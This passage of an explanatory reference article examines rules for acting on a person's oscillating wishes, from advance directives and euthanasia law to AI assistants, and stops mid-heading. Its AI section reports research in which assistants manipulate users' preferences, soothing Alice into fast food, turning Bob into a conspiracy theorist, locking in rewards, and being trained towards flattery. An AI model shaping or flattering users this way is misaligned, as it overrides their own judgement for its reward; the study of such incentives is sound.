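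*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) reports that Swiss patients can refuse treatment in advance, even where this may shorten their lives. Doctors must comply unless the directive breaks the law or they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. The exception for current wishes works like the first form of the conditional rule, since doctors may no longer have to follow an earlier refusal if the patient no longer seems to hold it.

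The conflict is sharpest when someone asks in advance for euthanasia and later loses capacity. In Canada, a patient who is near death and may lose capacity can agree with her doctor on a date and waive the final confirmation of consent. If she has lost capacity by then but refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, the doctor must stop despite her earlier consent. Involuntary reactions to being touched don't count as refusal.

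The Dutch Supreme Court took a different approach in 2020, in the case of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. She had made a written request for euthanasia, but after moving to a nursing home she gave conflicting answers about whether she wanted to die. Her doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she got up during the procedure, relatives held her down. The court ruled that a doctor may follow a written request even if the patient can no longer confirm it. The ruling gives the woman's earlier wishes the same kind of authority as Maya's directive, but Maya, unlike her, will recover and can then say whether the doctors were right.

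## AI assistants: which of a user's changing wishes they follow

When doctors treat Maya against her will, they follow a directive that she helped write and that a judge can check. An AI assistant follows whatever its developers trained it to maximise, and the developers may never have decided whether that means what the user wanted at the start, wants now or will want later.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on that choice. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. So far she is in the same position as Owen with his cigarettes.

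Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up regularly eating fast food and feeling content about it, which would have horrified her earlier self. Alice's assistant learns much less by asking her what she wants than Owen's does by asking him in the morning whether he still wants to smoke, because Alice's assistant has been shaping her answer.

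### A model in which wishes can change

Developers often describe an assistant's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the assistant takes an action based on its situation and receives a reward, and it tries to make the total reward as large as possible. A fixed reward function represents what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues allow that function to change, including in response to the assistant's own actions.

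| Symbol | Meaning | For the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The situation | Which job she has |
| θ | Her state of mind | Whether she wants to nurse or to teach |
| *a* | What the assistant does | Sends an application, or does nothing |
| *T*(*s*′, θ′ \| *s*, θ, *a*) | How likely each next situation and state of mind are | How likely she is to get the job and then to tire of it |
| *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | How she rates a step when in state of mind θ | What she thinks of the move |

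The state of mind θ includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because developers' methods for learning what people want can't easily separate the three. Nadia's craving would therefore change θ, even though she never stops wanting to quit.

The subscript on *R* is the state of mind from which a user rates a step, which may differ from her state of mind when the step happens. If θ₃ is her state of mind at step 3, then *R* with subscript θ₃ gives what Hare calls her now-for-now preference when applied to step 3, and her now-for-then preference when applied to step 8.

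The model yields advice only after someone adds an objective, a formula that scores a whole sequence of steps and states of mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

### The would-be poet

One test case adapts a story by Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates every further step of that life at −10.

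| Objective | Whose ratings count | Advice about Derek | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each step, added up over the whole plan | Leave him alone | Conditional, by attitude while living it |
| Myopic | His at this step, without looking ahead | Encourage him | Now-for-now |
| Initial | His at the start | Encourage him throughout | None |
| Final | His at the end | Encourage him until the last step, then stop | None |
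| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each step without the assistant | Encourage him | None |
| Constrained real-time | His at each step, but the assistant must not alter how his wishes develop | Leave him alone | Conditional, with a ban on influence |
| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that the developers choose | Encourage him if they choose the ambitious one, otherwise leave him alone | None |
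| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind he could reach, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Voting, but unanimous |

When several policies tie for best, Carroll and colleagues list the one they like least, so a myopic assistant might do better than the table suggests.

The initial objective works like Alice's first instruction or Maya's directive, except that nobody asked Derek whether he wanted to bind himself. It makes the assistant push him to keep writing forever, at −10 a step, for an ambition he no longer has.

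The final objective rates everything by Derek's wishes at the end, which explains its odd advice if his ambition revives once the assistant stops encouraging him. The assistant then keeps him writing and miserable until just before the end, and stops so that he is ambitious again when he looks back and will approve of it all.

The real-time objective rates each step by the wishes the user has at that step. This is close to Hare's sum and to Bykvist's diagonal for periods of a life. The objective counts later steps as well as the current one, so an assistant using it doesn't follow every swing in the user's wishes. As with the diagonal, the woman in the marriage example would stay single.

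No objective in the table corresponds to the duration-weighted rule. In the same notation, the rule would have every state of mind she passes through rate every step, and then take the average over *H* steps:

*U* = (1/*H*) × Σᵢ Σₜ *R*_θᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Replacing 1/*H* with weights that differ between selves would give a version of Pettigrew's average.

### When both selves disagree with the total

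Carroll and colleagues are wary of the real-time objective, partly because of a case in which two states of mind agree about what the assistant should do.

| | Do nothing | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in her original state of mind | 5 | 0 |
| Rating in her influenced state of mind | 25 | 20 |

In both states of mind, she would rather the assistant did nothing. If it influences her, she is in the second state at the next step, and if it does nothing, she is in the first. Doing nothing for all ten steps scores 5 each time, or 50 in total. Influencing her for nine steps and doing nothing at the tenth scores 0 once, 20 eight times and 25 at the end, or 185 in total. An assistant that maximizes the real-time objective therefore influences her nine times, even though she would rather it didn't each time.

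This is another form of the conflict between Bykvist's diagonal and Dominance. She prefers being left alone whichever state of mind she is in, but she rates every outcome higher when she is under the influence. Bykvist gave up Dominance, whereas Carroll and colleagues lean towards respecting a judgement on which all her selves agree. They also point out that the total is meaningful only if a 20 in one state of mind can be compared with a 5 in another, which is the assumption Bricker had to make about March and June. The case for overruling her depends entirely on that comparison, so an assistant that learned its numbers from clicks or star ratings would have very weak grounds for doing so.

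### A veto for every self

The objective called ParetoUD avoids the comparison. It allows a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as having the assistant do nothing:

*EU*_θ(policy) ≥ *EU*_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Here *EU*_θ is the total she would expect the policy to earn if she rated every step from state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another.

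The trouble is that doing nothing always passes and is sometimes the only option that does. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired.

| | Do nothing | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| Rating when tired | 10 | −100 |
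| Rating when energised | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the trainer nudges Diana at *k* of three steps. Tired Diana rates the whole plan at 30 − 110*k*, and energised Diana rates it at 200*k* − 300. Each nudge lowers tired Diana's rating and raises energised Diana's, so tired Diana vetoes any plan that includes a nudge. The trainer can only do nothing, even though energised Diana rates that at −300.

A formula that ignores tired Diana's veto would also let Bob's assistant turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the same numbers describe both cases. The assistant would do this by showing him conspiracy theories, after which he would want to see more of them. Someone who approves of nudging Diana may be appalled at converting Bob, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that no formula based only on the ratings and how they change can treat the two cases differently. Developers would have to use other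 information, such as whether Diana endorses being tired.

Diana wants nothing done when she is tired. A veto can also produce paralysis in a stricter sense, where nothing is done even though the person wants something done in every mood. An example is the woman who stays in a hotel because she can't settle on S or T. Suppose that in each mood she rates a month in the city she then prefers at 10, a month in the other at 0 and a month in the hotel at *h*, and that moving is free. A month in S instead of the hotel is rated 10 − *h* higher in one mood and *h* lower in the other, and the reverse is true of T. The sum of the two moods' ratings therefore changes by 10 − 2*h* for each month she spends in either city instead of the hotel.

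If *h* is 6, that is a loss of 2, so any plan that takes her out of the hotel is worse than staying by the ratings of at least one mood. That mood's veto blocks the plan, and she stays for all ten months even though she wants to leave in every one of them. If *h* is 2, five months in each city scores 50 in both moods, against 20 for staying, so the plan passes. The veto therefore keeps her in a fairly comfortable hotel but allows her to leave a bad one.

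The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. If an assistant already pays her hotel bill every week, doing nothing could mean paying it again or leaving it unpaid.

### How an assistant can cause swings

The objectives so far have used fixed plans. An assistant can instead reassess the user's wishes at each step and plan ahead using only that assessment. Carroll and colleagues find that such an assistant encourages Derek when he is ambitious and stops when he is unhappy. If stopping revives his ambition, as the advice under the final objective suggests, the assistant will encourage him again, and he will go back and forth for as long as he uses it. He would never have tried to be a poet without the assistant, so the assistant causes all of the swings. Developers might easily choose this design because it always acts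 on the user's current wishes.

An assistant that looks only one step ahead can do similar harm. Carroll and colleagues model a recommender system, which chooses what a user sees online. In their model, clickbait gets a good rating at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later ratings fall. A system that plans only one step ahead still shows it. If developers scored the nurse's assistant on how happy she was in the month after each request, it would score very well, because she is content for the first three months after every move.

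Longer plans remove some of these incentives and create others. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where the user has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and she can't return from the second state to the first. They prove that if her long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it ever could be without it, every best policy under the real-time objective changes her, provided that the assistant plans far enough ahead. She objects to the change only for a while, so over a long enough plan the later gains outweigh that loss. In the example of Diana's trainer, planning three steps ahead instead of two is enough to favor nudging her. Over two steps, leaving her alone scores 20 and nudging her scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 30 and nudging her scores 100.

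Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the advice depends on whether the number of steps planned is odd or even. In a simplified version, the assistant can settle the user in a life she rates at 1 a step, or leave her in one whose first step is worth slightly more than 0 and whose later steps alternate between 2 and 0. Over two steps, the alternating life scores slightly more than 2 and the settled life scores 2. Over three, the alternating life still scores slightly more than 2, but the settled life scores 3. The alternating life scores higher again over four steps and lower over five, because a plan with an even number of steps ends on a good one. Carroll and colleagues call such examples contrived and don't expect them often in practice. For people whose lives really do alternate, though, an assistant that plans by the month could recommend a different life depending on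 which month its plan ends in.

### How an assistant can prevent swings

An assistant can also hold a user in one phase. If it learned Bob's wishes after he had become a conspiracy theorist and follows the initial objective, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again at regular intervals may not help, because he will ask for more of the same while the lock-in works. For someone whose preferences alternate, the phase she was in when she set up the assistant could become permanent.

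An assistant may try to prevent a wish from changing before any change has begun. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in a cooking game, where the player can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes. Doing a task makes the player like it more. If θ is the player's taste for onions, on a scale from 0 to 1, delivering one onion raises it to (1 + θ)/2, so a player who starts at 0 reaches 1/2 after one onion. A robot that serves the player's initial taste has a reason to block the way to the onions, because a player who came to enjoy them would deliver fewer dishes. A career assistant would be doing the same if it hid teaching vacancies from a contented nurse in case she developed a taste for teaching.

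An assistant that can change a user's wishes can also decide the outcome of a vote or a duration count. Suppose each of Diana's three steps counts as one vote. If the trainer leaves her alone, she is tired at every step, and doing nothing wins by three votes to none. If it nudges her every time, she is tired once and energised twice, and nudging wins by two to one. Either way, a majority supports what the trainer did. For the nurse, whose preferences are anti-adaptive, the count went against whichever job the assistant chose. In both cases the count cannot guide the assistant's choice, because that choice determines which wishes are counted.

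The constrained objective bans all influence on a user's wishes, so an assistant that follows it can give almost no help when those wishes are anti-adaptive. The nurse starts to miss the wards because she has moved to a school. If the assistant helps her move sooner than she would have alone, it also changes when she starts wanting to return. It can leave her wishes exactly as they would have been only by leaving her job history as it would have been too. In most of the paper's examples, this objective allows no policy except doing nothing.

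These are all small invented cases, and Carroll and colleagues tested none of them on people. They do argue that real systems resemble some of the objectives. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses the user's ratings at each moment, which is the real-time objective. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare finished replies and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Since people judge a reply after reading it, this training resembles the final objective, and it rewards replies that win the reader over by any means, including flattery. For example, a nurse who is longing to teach and asks whether to resign may well prefer the reply that tells her to.

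### Memory and the newest preference

An assistant's memory, as well as its training, affects which wishes it serves. Many assistants now store notes about the user and look them up in later conversations, and what they store limits the rules they can follow. The now-for-now rule needs only the latest wish, while duration-weighting and voting need a dated history. Bykvist's form of the conditional rule needs a record of how the user felt about each option while she had it.

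*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember. In one of its five tasks, a simulated user states a preference and later replaces it. For example, a user says they dislike music theory but later asks to study chord progressions. The assistant should recommend beginner's material on theory and harmony, and it loses marks if it follows the old dislike.

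Given the whole conversation, the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly 28% of the time and followed the outdated preference 56% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 78% of the time and followed the outdated preference 16% of the time. Adding a separate memory system made DeepSeek follow outdated preferences more often in all seven cases, and with one system it did so 49% of the time. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do much better.

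Failure to find the new preference explains only some of these errors. When Qwen used a memory system called A-Mem, the system retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, but Qwen answered only 24% of those cases correctly. Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy on this task with every memory set-up tested.

Treating the newest preference as the right one works well for lasting changes, which are probably the most common kind, but for a reversing preference it amounts to the now-for-now rule. An assistant with a perfect score on this task would help the nurse apply to a school, then to a hospital, then to a school again, each time treating the opposite wish as out of date. Since Xiang and colleagues give each simulated user only one old preference and one new one, the task doesn't test what an assistant would do with someone who returns to an earlier preference.

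Another of their tasks concerns the difference between a swing in preference and an ordinary change in circumstances. A user who always takes the cheapest transport asks about a trip with tired parents, one of whom has bad knees. The assistant should suggest a direct or accessible route without concluding that the user has stopped caring about price. An assistant that did conclude this would wrongly record two reversals, one for the trip and another when the user went back to choosing the cheapest transport.

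### Keeping the history

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, observe that earlier tests of personal assistants often include only a single update to a preference. Their test set, PersonaMem-Evo, has longer sequences. One user enjoys strenuous hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and takes up light trail walks after recovering. The set contains 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users, whose conversations average about 175,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The 129 questions about how a preference is developing require an assistant to combine two to ten earlier pieces of evidence, with a median of six.

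The hiker's preferences change for reasons, and the last change doesn't restore the original preference. An assistant that knows about the injury can understand the whole sequence. The woman who moves between city and country can explain her changes only by saying that she wants whichever place she has left.

Xu and colleagues also propose a memory that would suit the nurse better than one that overwrites old notes. Whenever the assistant revises a note, it saves the old version, the new version, the date, the reason for the change and the evidence. It normally uses the latest version, but looks up earlier ones when a question depends on them. Across all of EvoArena, which also covers software and computer administration, this raised accuracy by a modest 1.5 percentage points on average, from a base of about 40%. The saved record contains nearly everything needed to apply the rules in this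 reference. An assistant could use it to tell the nurse that this would be her fourth resignation and how long she stayed content after each of the first three.

A good test of how assistants handle oscillating preferences would simulate users who return to the same preference at least twice. It would score the whole series of decisions, with a deduction for each switch. If it scored each answer separately, an assistant that followed every swing could get full marks even if the cost of switching bankrupted the user.

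### A moving average of wishes

Between keeping only the newest wish and keeping every wish, an assistant can keep an average that gives more weight to recent sessions. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, use two averages. One covers a window of recent turns and treats them equally. The other is an exponential moving average, which the assistant updates each time by

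new average = (1 − *w*) × old average + *w* × latest observation

where *w* is the weight on the latest observation. The assistant then blends the two averages. Their system tracks only style, such as how long, formal or humorous the user likes replies to be, but the same arithmetic would work for a choice between two jobs.

Suppose a user wants an option in three sessions and then wants the opposite. Each session for the option scores +1, and each session against it scores −1. The average score starts at 0, and the assistant favours the option while the average is positive.

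| Session | Wish | Average with *w* = 0.5 | Average with *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | For | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 3 | For | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Against | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Against | −0.53 | −0.05 |

With a weight of 0.5, the assistant changes sides after one contrary session, and with 0.2, after two. If the average instead starts at the first session's score of +1, a weight of 0.5 gives a tie after one contrary session and a change after two, while a weight of 0.2 gives a change only after four. A developer could set the starting value without much thought and double the wait for some users.

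Blending in the recent window slows the faster average. With a three-session window, an equal blend and a weight of 0.5, the combined score is still positive after session 4, at about 0.14, and turns negative after session 5.

The moving average's one clear advantage over a plain count of time is that it responds faster to a lasting change. The count took more than ten years to reflect Ruth's lasting wish to leave Paul. With a weight of 0.2, the average switches to the new wish after four contrary sessions, however long the earlier wish lasted.

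Averaging helps little when a user alternates, though. If she changes her mind at every session, starting from an average of 0, the average changes sign every time, whatever the weight. A smaller weight makes the swings smaller, but an assistant that goes only by the sign will still follow each one. The assistant could instead switch only when the average passes some margin, say 0.3 on either side of zero. With a weight of 0.2, the average for a user who alternates every session never gets beyond 0.2 in either direction, so the assistant doesn't switch, while the lasting change in the table passes −0.3 after four contrary sessions. But when people alternate, each phase often lasts for months, which is long enough to move the average past any margin that a lasting change can pass.

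Sun and colleagues' system also compares the recent window with the moving average and treats a large gap as a sign that the user has changed. In their demonstration, a user who has been asking for short jokes then wants a serious explanation of quantum computing, and the system detects the shift at the first serious message. This signal would detect each of the nurse's swings promptly, but it wouldn't show that she had swung before, because the two averages don't record how often she has been on either side.

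### Change, alternation or noise

A session in which a user contradicts an earlier wish may also mean very little. People give different answers to the same question because they are tired or distracted, or because the options are close. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with a serious moral choice. For each pair of imaginary patients, participants chose which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years of life to be gained and past drinking.

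Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent about pairs that required more trade-offs.

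Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Some people seemed to change their method by considering fewer features as they went on, while others seemed to vary at random. AI models trained to predict people's choices had an error rate 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people.

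Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. A reversing preference fits neither description well. The nurse isn't tired or careless when she says she wants to teach, but she hasn't reached a new settled view either.

Their measure of consistency for a repeated pair is the share of a person's answers that match her most common answer. It takes no account of order, so it gives the same score to three very different people:

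| Answers in three sessions, two per session | Score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AA, BB | 4/6 | A lasting change |
| AA, BB, AA | 4/6 | A reversal and return |
| AB, AA, BA | 4/6 | Noise |

Participants in the study answered each question twice per session, which allows a better comparison. Someone who answers at random, choosing A 80% of the time, will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, whether the two answers come minutes or days apart. Someone with a reversing preference will almost always give the same answer within a session but often change it between sessions. The third person in the table contradicts herself on the same day, which points to random answering. The first two do not, and only further sessions could distinguish between them.

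Choosing between strangers for two weeks differs greatly from choosing one's own career, so the study's rates may not carry over. An assistant with a memory could still use the comparison. It could ask the nurse on a few ordinary days within the same fortnight, and again some months later, which job she wants. If her answers differ within the fortnight, it should not send any applications yet. If they agree within each round of asking but reverse between seasons, it should show her the record of her answers before she resigns.

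## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases are marriage, moving between city and country, changing jobs, parting and reuniting, smoking, medical treatment, and a user whose AI assistant can influence what he wants. The table below is for an assistant that keeps a running record of the person's wishes, gives each phase one ballot, and leaves things as they are after a tie. It uses Bykvist's form of the conditional rule, which is based on how people rate each option while they have it. Smoking has two rows because Nadia only has cravings, whereas Owen changes his mind. Treatment also has two, because Maya recovers from each manic episode, whereas Ingrid is dying.

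"Paralysis" marks a tie, and "no answer" means that the rule lacks something it needs, such as a rating.

| Case | Now-for-now | Duration-weighted | Voting | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Flip-flopping | Flip-flopping, more slowly | Paralysis | Stable: single |
| City and country | Flip-flopping if the new taste fades fast | The same, more slowly | Paralysis | Stable: no move |
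| Nursing and teaching | Flip-flopping if a move costs over three months' satisfaction | The same, more slowly | Paralysis | No answer until someone decides how to add up fading ratings |
| Ruth and Paul | Flip-flopping | Paralysis | Paralysis | Paralysis, unless separate flats are an option |
| Smoking: Nadia, endorsed wishes only | Stable: no cigarettes | Stable: no cigarettes | Stable: no cigarettes | Stable: no cigarettes |
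| Smoking: Owen | Flip-flopping | Flip-flopping, with a delay | Paralysis | No answer without his ratings |
| Treatment: Maya, manic wishes included | Flip-flopping: plans to treat her, then doesn't | Stable: treatment, if she is mostly well | Paralysis | Stable: treatment, if untreated mania does lasting damage |
| Treatment: Ingrid | Stable only because she dies on day 3 | Stable: she lives | Paralysis on her bad days, so she lives | No answer: she can't rate being dead |
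| AI assistant: Derek the would-be poet | Flip-flopping if his ambition revives | The same, more slowly | Paralysis, with him writing unhappily | Stable: leave him alone |

The ties in the voting column arise as they did for Ruth. The second wish can match the first in number of phases but never exceed it, so the first recorded wish always stands. The nurse therefore stays on the wards and Derek stays at his desk, whatever either of them later thinks.

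Under the now-for-now rule, the assistant keeps switching back and forth because it considers neither the cost of a move nor how long the wish will last. When people want whatever they lack, counting the months they have held each wish slows the switching but doesn't stop it. The count gives steadier results for Maya and Ingrid because illness causes their swings, and one wish lasts longer in total than the other. But even when something other than the choice causes the swings, the count can lag badly. If the assistant starts counting Owen's wishes in January, it begins buying him cigarettes in June, just as he decides to quit again.

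The conditional rule gives a stable answer when the person has ratings that hold steady. Ruth's case shows how much that answer can depend on which options the assistant asks about. If her ratings in each mood stay the same wherever she lives, living with Paul and separating both average 6. Keeping separate flats averages 7, so it comes out ahead if the assistant asks about it.

### Five features that separate the cases

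| Case | Does having the option cause the swing? | Do both wishes have equal standing? | What does a switch cost? | Is the next swing predictable? | Can the person undo a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Yes | Yes | A wedding or a divorce | Yes | Largely |
| City and country | Yes | Yes | €4,000 | Yes, within a year | Yes |
| Nursing and teaching | Yes | Yes | An application and some goodwill | Yes, after three months | While both employers will have her |
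| Ruth and Paul | Not in the example | Yes, unless he threatens her | Trust, and sometimes Paul's flat | In the example, but less so in life | Only if Paul agrees |
| Nadia | No | No | Going through withdrawal again | Partly | Yes, apart from harm to her health |
| Owen | Unclear | Yes | Going through withdrawal again | No | Yes, apart from harm to his health |
| Maya | No | Disputed | Debt, or forced treatment | She knows it will come, but not when | Sometimes |
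| Ingrid | No | Yes | Her remaining days, if she dies | No | Not if she dies |
| Derek | Yes | Unclear | Unhappy stretches as a poet | To his assistant, yes | In the example, yes |

An assistant should first check whether each wish should count, because that can settle the case. Once it sets aside Nadia's craving, only one wish is left and all four rules agree. For Maya, people disagree about whether her manic wishes should count, and choosing a different rule doesn't resolve that disagreement.

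The cause of the swing determines whether counting can help. Ingrid's doctor can add up her good and bad days because, as long as Ingrid is alive, the total doesn't depend on which wish the doctor favours, whereas the nurse's total depends on where her assistant puts her. Memory can also cause a swing. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes someone who plans a career that suits her but finds months later that the plan no longer moves her. She hasn't reconsidered it or learned anything decisive, but she now remembers its disappointments more vividly. An assistant that kept notes from her enthusiastic months could read them back to her before she gives up the plan.

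Whether a wish is worth following depends on how burdensome switching is and how soon the person's preference will change again. If the person can't undo the choice, the assistant has to get it right the first time.

### A threshold for switching

An assistant can add a threshold to the now-for-now rule, so that it acts on a swing only if the expected gain over the wish's likely duration exceeds the switching cost. Suppose it is worth 1 a month to someone to live where she wants, and a move costs 5. If her new wish will last 3 months, moving would leave her 2 worse off, so she should stay. If it will last 12 months, moving would leave her 7 better off.

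That calculation assumes that she won't mind where she lives once the wish has ended, but someone whose wishes alternate will want to go back. Suppose her wishes change every 7 months wherever she is. The threshold approves every move, since 7 is more than 5. But in each 14-month cycle, the two moves are as bad for her as 10 months in the wrong place and spare her only 7, so she would do better never to move. When wishes change on fixed dates, each must last more than 10 months, twice the original threshold, for moving to be worthwhile. The 12-month wish still meets this condition, but each round trip now gains her the equivalent of only 2 months.

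How long the nurse's wish lasts depends on whether the assistant acts on it. She benefits from each move for the three months she enjoys the new job, so three months is the figure to use. Staying put would never make her content again, so the threshold doesn't double as it did for the woman whose wishes follow the calendar. Even so, a move isn't worthwhile at a cost of 5.

The same threshold can limit the switching under a duration count. It doesn't fit a vote, because ballots don't record how much the person would gain. It also differs from a waiting period, such as those for assisted dying, which tests how long a wish has already lasted and so gives only indirect evidence of how long it will continue.

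### When the assistant doesn't know how long the wish will last

In the earlier case of the woman who won't mind where she lives once her wish to move has passed, suppose the wish will last either 3 months or 12. The assistant can move her now, or wait three months and move her only if she still wants to go. Waiting leaves her somewhere she doesn't want to be for three months if the wish lasts 12, but saves her a pointless move if it lasts only 3.

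| Chance that the wish lasts 12 months | Average gain from moving now | Average gain from waiting three months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

At 30%, for example, the expected duration is 5.7 months, so moving now gains 5.7 − 5 = 0.7. If the assistant waits, there is a 30% chance that nine months of the wish remain, and moving then gains 9 − 5 = 4, so the average gain from waiting is 1.2. The simple threshold allows an immediate move once the chance passes 22%, but waiting is better until the chance reaches 40%.

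Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, derived a similar result for a firm that can pay to enter or leave a market. The price of its product follows a random walk, so past changes don't help to predict the next one. Dixit treats being idle and being active as options, and the firm exchanges one for the other when it enters or leaves. Say the running cost is 10 per unit, and interest on the costs of entering and leaving comes to 2 and 1 per unit. A firm that expected today's price to last would enter above 12 and leave below 9. If the price is uncertain, the firm should enter only when the price is some way above 12 and leave only when it is some way below 9.

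Between those two triggers, the firm keeps doing whatever it was doing. Two identical firms facing the same price may behave differently because of their histories, an effect called hysteresis. In Dixit's numerical examples, the effect is substantial even when the costs of entering and leaving are small.

The reasoning carries over to a person whose preference drifts. Let *x* be how much better a month of teaching would be for her than a month of nursing, and suppose that *x* wanders at random in small steps, typically changing by σ over a month. If a move costs *c* and she doesn't discount the future, she should switch to teaching when *x* rises to *h* and back to nursing when it falls to −*h*, where

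*h* = (1.5 × *c* × σ²)^(1/3)

At that point, the benefit of being in the other job, including the freedom to leave it later, equals the cost of moving. With *c* = 5 and σ = 0.2, *h* is about 0.67, so a gain of 1 a month justifies a move. If her preference is twice as changeable, with σ = 0.4, *h* rises to about 1.06 and the same gain no longer does. Cutting the cost of a move to an eighth only halves *h*, which helps explain why small costs matter so much.

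Waiting isn't always best, though. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studies a firm whose research project might not lead to a discovery. As in Dixit's model, the firm should be slow to start, but it may be right to abandon the project early, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

People who alternate also differ from Dixit's firm because their next swing is often predictable. *Keeping Your Options Open* applies option reasoning to Joe, a bachelor who puts off marriage because he can't know whether a couple will stay compatible, couldn't recover what he had invested in a failed marriage, and would find divorce costly. Joe may learn something by waiting, but the woman who wants to be single whenever she is married won't, because she already knows what will happen.

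### Sticking to a plan

A person may also have a reason to keep to a decision because she has made it, even if she would lose nothing by changing course. This idea is most plausible when she can't rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a small bonus doesn't settle the choice. Someone torn between a scuba trip and a safari may still be torn after an offer of $50 to take the safari. If the trips were exactly equally good, the $50 would settle the choice.

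Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. The young man thinks neither duty outweighs the other. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Both times he acts on something he values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well across time, because he has dropped a plan he could have carried out without betraying his values. Bratman calls this shuffling. *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* quotes his earlier description of it as "lurching from one plan-like commitment to another incompatible commitment".

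Bratman's first argument for why it matters whether a person's plans connect is that plans exist to settle questions, so governing oneself over time means letting plans settle them. He admits the argument is inconclusive, since a critic could reply that a plan settles a question only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour it.

Bratman's second argument is that someone who carries out her own plan acts "together" with herself over time, much as several people act together on a shared project. People who share a project rely on each other's intentions, adjust to what the others do and make detailed plans that fit with theirs. Bratman finds similar links in someone who decides beforehand how to answer a question at an evening interview and then answers it that way. Her earlier self relies on her to follow through, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit the earlier plan.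 She can't influence her earlier self in return, but later generations of cathedral builders can't influence earlier ones either.

Bratman distinguishes this from a bargain between selves, because an earlier self won't be around to respond if a later one breaks the deal. That objection is weaker for people whose preferences alternate. Ruth's wish to live with Paul comes back, and she can then refuse to honour an arrangement she broke in her other mood.

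This gives the young man a reason to stick with his plan only if he cares about governing his own life over time. Bratman thinks that a self-governing planner does care, and that this aim is worthwhile, unlike a mere liking for tidy consistency. Even so, the aim may not settle the choice. If staying and fighting are incommensurable, adding this reason to stay may leave them incommensurable, just as adding the $50 did. Other aims may also outweigh it. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, calls the result a "modest plan conservatism".

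This argument helps with some ties. If someone chose one of two cities after careful thought and is now torn again, she has a reason to stay where she is. But the argument doesn't support every existing arrangement. The woman in the hotel never planned to live there, so a tie between the two cities gives her no reason to stay in the hotel.

Plan stability does less to stop flip-flopping, because at the moment of a swing the nurse prefers teaching and isn't torn. Bratman's closest example is someone who resolves to have one drink at a party, knowing that once there she will think it better to drink more, and that she will regret it afterwards. Her concern to govern her own life may then be strong enough to change what she favours at the party, though it won't always be.

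Bratman uses later regret to keep this argument from proving too much. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone earns a large reward for deciding to drink a disgusting toxin later, whether or not she drinks it. Once she has the money, sticking to her decision would only make her ill, and she would regret it. Bratman therefore holds that a self-governing planner should consider how she will feel when the plan is over. But if Ruth resists a wish to leave Paul, she may be glad one month and sorry the next. The regret test gives her a clear answer only if something fixes the date on which she looks back.

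Bratman also distinguishes governing oneself from managing oneself. Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully but doesn't govern himself. The same seems true of Maya if doctors treat her by force under her directive. Forcing treatment on her may still be right, but Bratman's argument for keeping to plans doesn't justify it.

### The time-slice reply

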